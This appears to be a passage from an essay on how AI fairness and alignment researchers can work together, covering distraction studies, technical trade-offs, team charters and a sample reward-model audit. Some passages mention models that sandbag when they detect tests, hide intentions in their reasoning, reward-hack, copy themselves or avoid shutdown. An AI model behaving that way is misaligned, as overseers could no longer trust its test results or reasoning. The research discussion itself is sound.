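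The best test so far is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in content but not tone. Participants then judged what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be.

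The table shows how the existential headlines changed average ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
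| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people worry more about catastrophe but did not consistently make them worry less about immediate harm. Participants in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

One result does suggest distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harm 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). The third study found a small rise instead, with an implied 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop of 0.42 is unlikely to be the usual effect. But the studies differed. In the second, half the participants were British and each participant rated one statement of each kind, while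 participants in the third rated every statement.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, overstates this experiment's findings when it concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Participants could rate every risk highly without making the trade-offs a foundation must make when it divides its budget. They also answered after reading only a few headlines, which is weak evidence about the effects of years of news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi studied the public's opinions and did not test what funders, doctoral students or government officials do.

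Häggström describes two earlier studies that point the same way. Grunewald tracked signs of attention to AI ethics after the open letters of spring 2023 and found that they increased substantially over the rest of the year. But GPT-4 had just come out, and interest in almost everything about AI was growing. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first read about safety concerns were more supportive of addressing ethical ones.

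It is harder to study whether funding for AI safety takes money away from fairness research. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research as an example of how the idea of extinction affects the allocation of resources. The sum shows the funder's priorities, but not that fairness research would otherwise have received the money. A donor worried about extinction might have spent it on preventing pandemics instead.

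Talent is different because a doctoral student who chooses catastrophic-risk research gives up most work on fairness. We don't know whether publicity about catastrophe brings enough new students into AI research to make up for this. The distraction argument therefore looks weak for public concern and untested for money and careers.

### Do the technical priorities conflict?

Even with unlimited money, the two groups might want developers to do incompatible things. Jha and colleagues argue that "alignment" has at least three meanings. Under task reliability, a system is aligned if it does what its developers want. Under social judiciousness, it is aligned if its use doesn't create or worsen harmful social trends, which is close to the concern of fairness research. Under takeover avoidance, the central concern of catastrophic-risk research, it must not pursue goals that would lead it to take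 control from people.

These meanings reflect different ideas about what causes harm. Many social harms come from systems that work badly, as when a face-recognition system misidentifies people because its training data contained too few people like them. A takeover would require a very capable system, so an improvement that reduces these social harms could increase the risk of a takeover.

Their main example is hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. Suppose the hiring assistant sometimes invents a career gap. A fairness researcher would want the developer to train it to be more accurate, because the errors would harm applicants. But a model with a more accurate picture of the world may also be better at noticing that someone is testing it and at deliberately underperforming on the test. An alignment researcher might therefore object to the training unless the developer added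 specific safeguards.

Nobody seems to have measured how large this possible conflict is. Jha and colleagues propose studying how often methods that reduce hallucination also increase the abilities a model needs for scheming. The answer probably depends on the method. Teaching the assistant to leave a field blank when it is unsure should add less to those abilities than teaching it more about the world. Developers also have strong commercial reasons to reduce hallucination, so a fairness researcher who avoided this work would hardly slow them down.

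The two groups could disagree more directly over the model's written reasoning. Jha and colleagues point out that training a model to avoid reasoning that looks undesirable can teach it to hide its intentions. If the hiring assistant wrote prejudiced comments before its recommendation, a fairness researcher might want to penalise them, while an alignment researcher might want to keep them as evidence. Talking could resolve this conflict, because an assistant that hides its prejudice but still acts on it is no better for applicants and is harder to audit.

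In other cases the two sides agree. Jha and colleagues accept that filtering training data and letting outsiders test models can serve several aims, although the DALL·E 2 filter shows that filtering can also make a model less fair. Outside testers with a limited budget have to choose what to test, and they might check whether a model can copy itself to other computers when the employer needed to know about discrimination. The EU's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent, but Jha and colleagues complain that its discussion of audits does not separate these meanings of alignment.

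They consider Roytburg and Miller's proposals for unifying the fields premature, because one can't tell from a network of authors whether their aims are compatible. They also reject the view that the aims rarely conflict in practice, because nobody has argued for it properly. The same standard applies to their own argument, which shows that conflicts can occur but not that conflicts are common enough to rule out most joint work.

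### Would agreement on method survive disagreement on values?

The physicists Galison studied disagreed about the electron but accepted the same experiment. Fairness and alignment researchers could likewise agree that paired applications measure the penalty for a career gap, and accept any result. They would still disagree about what to do about it.

Suppose they have money for only one repair to the assistant. One repair would spare 1,000 applicants a year an unfair rejection. The other would cut by one in 100 million the yearly chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people, which on average saves one life a year. Even if they accept all these numbers, someone who adds up harm impartially may choose the second repair, while someone who gives priority to people who are already disadvantaged may choose the first.

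If one of them instead thought the reduction in risk was 1,000 times smaller, the second repair would, by that estimate, save one life every 1,000 years on average. Most people who accepted that estimate would choose the applicants, whatever their values. An apparent clash of values may therefore be a disagreement about probability, which evidence can sometimes reduce. Bristow and colleagues think the divide comes partly from differing estimates of the chance of uncontrollable AI.

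Values can also enter the method. Großmann gives the example of early work on removing gender from word embeddings. The researchers removed the link between "receptionist" and women but kept the one between "queen" and women, because they judged the first to be a stereotype and the second to be part of the word's meaning. Two researchers could run the same code and disagree about which words should lose their link to gender.

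Großmann also discusses a 2025 paper by Dai and Xiao, who argue that developers can manage conflicting objectives together without resolving the conflict. Großmann accepts that this can produce useful systems but says someone must keep making choices about values. Agreement on method is therefore most likely to last while a team reports separate results, such as the size of a hiring gap and the rate of reward hacking, and to fail when the team has to combine them into a single score or decide which problem to fix.

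### Which problems suit which arrangement?

No study has compared integration, division and open contest for these two communities. The suggestions in the table are inferences from general research on teams and from the technical examples. They depend mainly on whether fixing one group's problem changes the other's, and on whether both groups want the system to exist.

| Problem | Arrangement that seems best | Reason |
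|---|---|---|
| Training a reward model on raters who disagree | Integration | The choice of raters and the strength of training affect each other |
| Making safeguards work equally well in every language | Integration | A weak language leaves its speakers unprotected and gives attackers a way in |
| Checking whether an assistant is fair only when it expects an audit | Integration | The test needs realistic applications and a way to detect that the model has recognised it |
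| Tracing how a network represents a goal | Division | The work is specialised, and fairness researchers can use the finished tool |
| Designing an appeal process for rejected applicants | Division | It depends on law and on the applicants' experience more than on the model's internal workings |
| Deciding whether the police should use facial recognition | Open contest | A better system would not satisfy people who want none |
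| Dividing public money between the two fields | Open contest | The choice depends on values and disputed probabilities |

Some problems will move between these categories. A fairness researcher and an alignment researcher might begin with separate studies of the hiring assistant because their questions seem unrelated. If the alignment researcher then changes the training to reduce reward hacking and the assistant penalizes career gaps more heavily, they have a reason to combine the studies. They can keep working separately if repeated changes by either researcher don't affect the other's results.

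## How should a joint project be set up?

When a fairness researcher and an alignment researcher find a problem they need each other to solve, such as how to train a reward model when raters disagree, they have several practical choices to make before collecting data. The evidence on these choices is direct if it comes from studies of scientific teams, indirect if it comes from studies of other teams, such as students or soldiers, and opinion if it rests on experience or argument. Applying any of it to fairness and alignment researchers is an inference.

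The National Academies sort their recommended practices into four stages: forming the team, planning the research, doing it and using the results. The table covers the first three.

| Choice | Stage | Suggestion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to recruit | Forming | Only people the tasks require, some of whom have worked together | Direct, but correlational |
| How many institutions | Forming | One, or two if the second has something essential | Direct, but correlational |
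| Shared vocabulary | Forming | A list of disputed terms and a structured discussion | Opinion for the list; direct but self-reported for the discussion |
| Written charter | Planning | A short agreement before work begins | Mostly indirect |
| Shared students or code | Planning | A student with a supervisor in each group, and one set of code | Direct but weak for students; opinion for code |
| Authorship and venue | Planning | Agree on both before there are results | Opinion |
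| Regular reviews | Doing | A short discussion after each milestone | Indirect, but strong |
| Evaluation plan | All | Track how the team works as well as what it publishes | Opinion |

Few tools for running scientific teams have been evaluated. In *What Team Science leaders really want*, Rolland, Glauber and colleagues (2026) looked for tools that had been tried with scientists and evaluated, even if only by asking participants whether they were satisfied. They found five, and they knew of none that had been tested rigorously in real conditions.

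### People and institutions

The National Academies advise listing a project's tasks first and then working out what expertise they require. Scientists often team up first, with people they know or met at a conference, and then look for a project. For the hiring assistant, the tasks would include writing realistic applications, recruiting raters and training the reward model. If one person can do two of these, the team can be smaller. Citation studies suggest that small teams produce more novel work, though that work takes longer to have an impact. They also suggest that newcomers disrupt small teams more than large ones.

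The studies of repeat collaborators by Cummings and Kiesler and by Leahey and colleagues are a reason to choose people who have worked together before. Few pairs of fairness and catastrophic-risk researchers have, so a team might recruit someone who has published in both fields, or run a one-month pilot before committing to a larger project. It should also ask candidates whether they think the other field's problem is worth studying.

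Cummings and Kiesler's results also favour keeping the project at one institution. Adding a second is worth the trouble if it can provide something the team can't get elsewhere, such as a company's reward model. In that case, it would be sensible to sign the data agreement before hiring anyone.

### A written charter

A team charter sets out what a team will do, who will do it and how members will settle disputes. Most studies of charters used students or other non-scientists. Teams with charters communicated better and were more satisfied, but the charters usually had no direct effect on performance. According to the National Academies, charters did improve performance when teams also had the right expertise or a good plan for the task itself.

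Collaboration Planning is a 90-minute session for scientists on the things teams most often fight about, including authorship, communication and project management. Thirteen US medical research centres applied to try out the tools that Rolland and colleagues had found, and 12 of them were interested in Collaboration Planning. That shows demand, but the researchers left the results for later papers.

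A charter for the hiring project should set out who owns the ratings, who can publish the assistant's failures and what happens if one group wants to leave. It is better suited to disputes about tasks and deadlines than to disputes about values. The team can decide in advance who will choose between two experiments if members disagree, but not how much a future catastrophe matters.

### Talking about assumptions

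The National Academies also recommend a glossary of words that members use differently. A joint AI team could start with "bias", "harm" and "robust". Writing a glossary takes little effort, but it won't reveal assumptions that nobody thinks to write down.

The Toolbox Dialogue Initiative runs workshops for this purpose. Laursen, Gonnerman and Crowley (2021), in *Improving philosophical dialogue interventions to better resolve problematic value pluralism*, describe how they work:

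1. The organisers write a set of statements about research, often with the team's leaders. One is "Value-neutral scientific research is possible."
2. Each member rates every statement from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) or answers "I don't know".
3. The members compare their ratings and discuss them, typically for about 90 minutes. The facilitator says little, and the team chooses which statements to talk about.
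4. The members rate the statements again.

The organisers deliberately make some statements strong or vague to start an argument. An earlier version used open questions, which participants were reluctant to answer. According to the Toolbox Dialogue Initiative's *Toolbox Sessions*, the team later receives a report with recommendations and meets the organisers to discuss it.

Fairness and alignment researchers could write their own statements, such as "A reward model that reproduces its raters' preferences is working correctly" or "A failure that has not yet hurt anyone deserves as much effort as one that has." If one member answers 1 and another answers 5, they can discuss the disagreement before they design the experiment.

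In an external evaluation in 2017, 83% of respondents felt better able to identify their own assumptions about research, and 75% felt better able to identify other people's. In *Enhancing cross-disciplinary science through philosophical dialogue*, which covers 20 workshops, Laursen and her co-authors found that participants formed more views on philosophical questions about science and became better at judging whether their team agreed. This evidence is direct, but much of it is self-reported, and Laursen and her co-authors belong to the initiative. It also doesn't show that the teams went on to do better research.

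The workshops' organizers say the workshops are better at revealing differences in values than at resolving them. Their example is two climate researchers who must choose a discount rate, which sets how much less a future cost counts than a present one. The researcher more concerned about people alive today might choose 5% a year, and the one more concerned about future generations might choose 1%. A loss of $1 million in 100 years then counts as about $7,600 today at 5%, or about $370,000 at 1%. The researchers could run the model with both rates, but the funder may want one answer, or one of them may think it is wrong to discount future people's interests at all. A joint AI team would have a similar problem in dividing its time between the failures of present systems and those of future ones.

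### Students, code and credit

Rolland and colleagues found five tools, one of which pairs doctoral students from different disciplines and builds their joint aims into both dissertations. According to the National Academies, students and mentors in the programme collaborated more, and two thirds of the students planned to continue collaborating. Dissertations from an older programme, which the US National Science Foundation ran from 1998 to 2013, tended to draw on more disciplines. But students who choose such programmes may already want to work across disciplines, and those who plan to keep collaborating may not do so.

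A student supervised jointly by a fairness researcher and a catastrophic-risk researcher could keep the two groups talking, because the student has to understand both halves of the thesis. The student also takes a risk, because researchers in each field may consider half the thesis irrelevant. Before the student starts, the supervisors should agree on at least one chapter that would count as good work in both fields.

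If the two groups share code, the fairness group's tests can run automatically every time the alignment group retrains the reward model. Both groups would then see at once whether a change has hurt some applicants. This would be more useful than only storing their files in the same place, since they could still ignore each other's work.

Interviews with scientists provide direct evidence that separate career rewards divide teams, but the proposed remedies are opinion. The National Academies want universities to give credit for different authorship roles and for papers in interdisciplinary journals. *Organizational change readiness for team science* (2026), a conceptual article, recommends written agreements on authorship and conflict. For a fairness and alignment team, the agreement should also say where the joint work will be published, since a FAccT paper and a LessWrong post help different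 members' careers. The team could publish the joint paper at one conference and write a technical report for the other audience. If each group publishes its own half first, there may be little new material left for the joint paper.

### Reviews and evaluation

In a debrief, team members discuss what they were trying to do, what happened, why it happened and what they will change. A 2013 meta-analysis found that debriefs improved performance by about 25%, and a later one with more studies found a larger effect. Most of the teams studied were not scientific teams. Debriefs seem particularly useful for complex tasks that give people little feedback as they go, which describes a lot of research. However, a research team may not notice a mistake for months, whereas a flight crew usually learns of one quickly.

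Teams got the best results from debriefs of no more than 20 minutes. They also did better when they led the discussion themselves than when an outside facilitator led it, especially if they had an objective record such as video. A joint AI team could use its training logs and a list of changes to the rating instructions as its record.

The National Academies want funders to require an evaluation plan that covers how the team works, what it produces and how the work affects its members. Most evaluations only count things like papers, patents and grants. Questionnaires on trust and conflict exist, but researchers developed most of them with other kinds of teams. A questionnaire should measure disagreement about the work separately from personal tension, because the National Academies report that such disagreement can sometimes improve performance, while personal tension reduces productivity.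 If fairness and alignment researchers report no disagreement about the work, they may be working separately.

### Agreeing on a test in advance

Some disagreements are worth testing in an experiment. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, define adversarial collaboration as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. Before anyone collects data, each side writes down its predictions, and they agree which results would count against whom. This makes it harder for the losing side to say afterwards that the experiment was unfair.

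In April 2025, *Nature* published the Cogitate Consortium's test of two theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory locates consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that consciousness requires the brain to broadcast information widely, with frontal areas playing a central part. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions, and researchers committed to neither measured the brain activity of 256 people looking at images. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony at the back of the brain, which did not appear. The workspace theory predicted a burst of frontal activity when an image disappeared, which was mostly absent. Neither side gave up its theory, but both now have to explain results they did not predict.

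The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a similar attempt for AI. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Over eight weeks the two groups read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds.

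| Median estimate | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Each group's estimate moved by about a fifth towards the other's, but the worried group's was still more than 160 times as high. Many participants said the arguments hadn't caused their change of view. The groups could summarise each other's reasoning well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100.

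*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents an adversarial collaboration as an exploration of the method's limits. One of the best questions to come out of it was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the institute expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

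The sceptics were not fairness researchers, so the exercise doesn't show how these two communities would argue. The forecasts also predate the attack on Hugging Face by AI agents, and the participants might answer differently now. Still, the exercise suggests that a joint team shouldn't require its members to agree about catastrophe before they work together. A prediction about how a reward model will behave is a better subject, because the team can check it within months.

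### Conferences and workshops

Roytburg and Miller observe that calls for papers from the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) still tend to separate the two communities' topics. The IASEAI conference has helped researchers study the divide, but a better measure of its success would be how many people from different sides write their first paper together after meeting there.

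IASEAI could encourage this by inviting papers that test a system for both reward hacking and unequal errors, and by assigning each paper a reviewer from each field. The conference might receive few such papers at first.

A Stanford workshop on sociotechnical AI safety brought safety researchers together with researchers on fairness and accountability. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety* summarises the talks. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the mathematics of reward hacking is a reason to involve more people in developing AI. Shalaleh Rismani of the Mila institute proposed a method of hazard analysis that starts by identifying possible harms and losses. Deep Ganguli presented Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution. The experiment is a joint product, but the team had trained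 the model before the workshop.

The summary describes topics for future research and plans for more events, but no projects that began at the workshop. Events alone may not lead to joint research. The National Academies describe a 2024 study of "innovation labs", facilitated workshops where early-career scientists develop new projects. Participants were more likely to intend to apply for grants than scientists who took part in an institute's normal activities, but the two groups hardly differed in research output or attitudes to collaboration. Organisers could offer a small grant to any pair, one researcher from each field, that leaves with a written plan, and check a year later what became of the plan.

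### A plan for a small audit

Suppose two fairness researchers and two alignment researchers at the same university want to audit the hiring assistant's reward model. They use an open language model, so that no company has to approve the results. They also pay three people with career gaps to advise them, in line with the National Academies' advice to involve people from outside science. They want to know whether better instructions to recruiters would be enough to protect applicants with career gaps. The project takes six months:

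1. **Weeks 1 to 3.** Everyone writes the charter, discusses ten statements about research and records their predictions.
2. **Weeks 4 to 9.** The fairness group writes 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in a career gap and sets them aside for testing. It also has recruiters rate draft recommendations for other applicants.
3. **Weeks 10 to 13.** The alignment group fits a reward model to the ratings. It trains one assistant lightly against the scores, with the drift penalty β at 1, and another one hard, with β at 0.1.
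4. **Weeks 14 to 17.** The fairness group runs the test pairs and picks out the worst cases. The alignment group finds out what raised the scores of those drafts.
5. **Weeks 18 to 23.** The groups use both results to rewrite the recruiters' instructions, then collect new ratings, retrain the assistants and repeat the test.
6. **Weeks 24 to 26.** They write one paper together.

Neither group can do step 5 without the other's results. After each step they hold a 20-minute debrief.

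The fairness researchers predict that the new instructions will at least halve the extra rejections of applicants with career gaps, even with hard training. The alignment researchers predict that the instructions won't, because training will exaggerate the remaining bias. The table shows what the earlier reward formula implies if recruiters reject half of the otherwise identical applicants without gaps.

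| Share of comparisons in which recruiters prefer to reject an applicant with a gap | Extra rejections per 100, light training | Extra rejections per 100, hard training |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (old instructions) | 10 | 48 |
| 55% | 5 | 38 |
| 52% | 2 | 19 |

Halving the recruiters' bias, from 60% to 55%, would only reduce the extra rejections after hard training from 48 to 38. The fairness researchers are right only if that number falls to 24, which requires the recruiters' share to drop to about 52.6%. The groups should also check that the lightly trained assistant still recognises unqualified applicants, because an assistant that has learned very little isn't a useful remedy.

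Hard training exaggerates chance errors in the ratings as well as bias. If the true share is 52%, a sample of 1,000 comparisons could easily show 49% to 55%. After hard training, that range becomes 10 fewer to 38 more rejections per 100. With 10,000 comparisons, the range is still 10 to 27 more, which includes the dividing line of 24. The team should therefore collect three separate sets of ratings under the new instructions, train an assistant on each, and agree beforehand to call the result undecided unless all three assistants' results fall on the same side of the line.

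The test won't settle whether two extra rejections per 100 are acceptable. The paper can report the number and let the authors explain their different views of it.

To measure integration, the team keeps a log of its main decisions and the evidence behind each one. At the end, one outsider from each field reads the log and the paper. They count how often each group changed its work because of the other's results, and judge which of the paper's main findings needed both groups. Outsiders should do this because the team would be tempted to count trivial changes. The score is the share of main findings that needed both groups, so three out of five is 60%. A co-acting team would score close to zero, however many papers it published. Nobody has validated this measure, so the team should publish the log for others to judge.

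The log is also useful during the project. If by week 17 it records no changes that either group made because of the other, the groups should ask whether the problem needs both of them, and perhaps finish the work as two separate papers.
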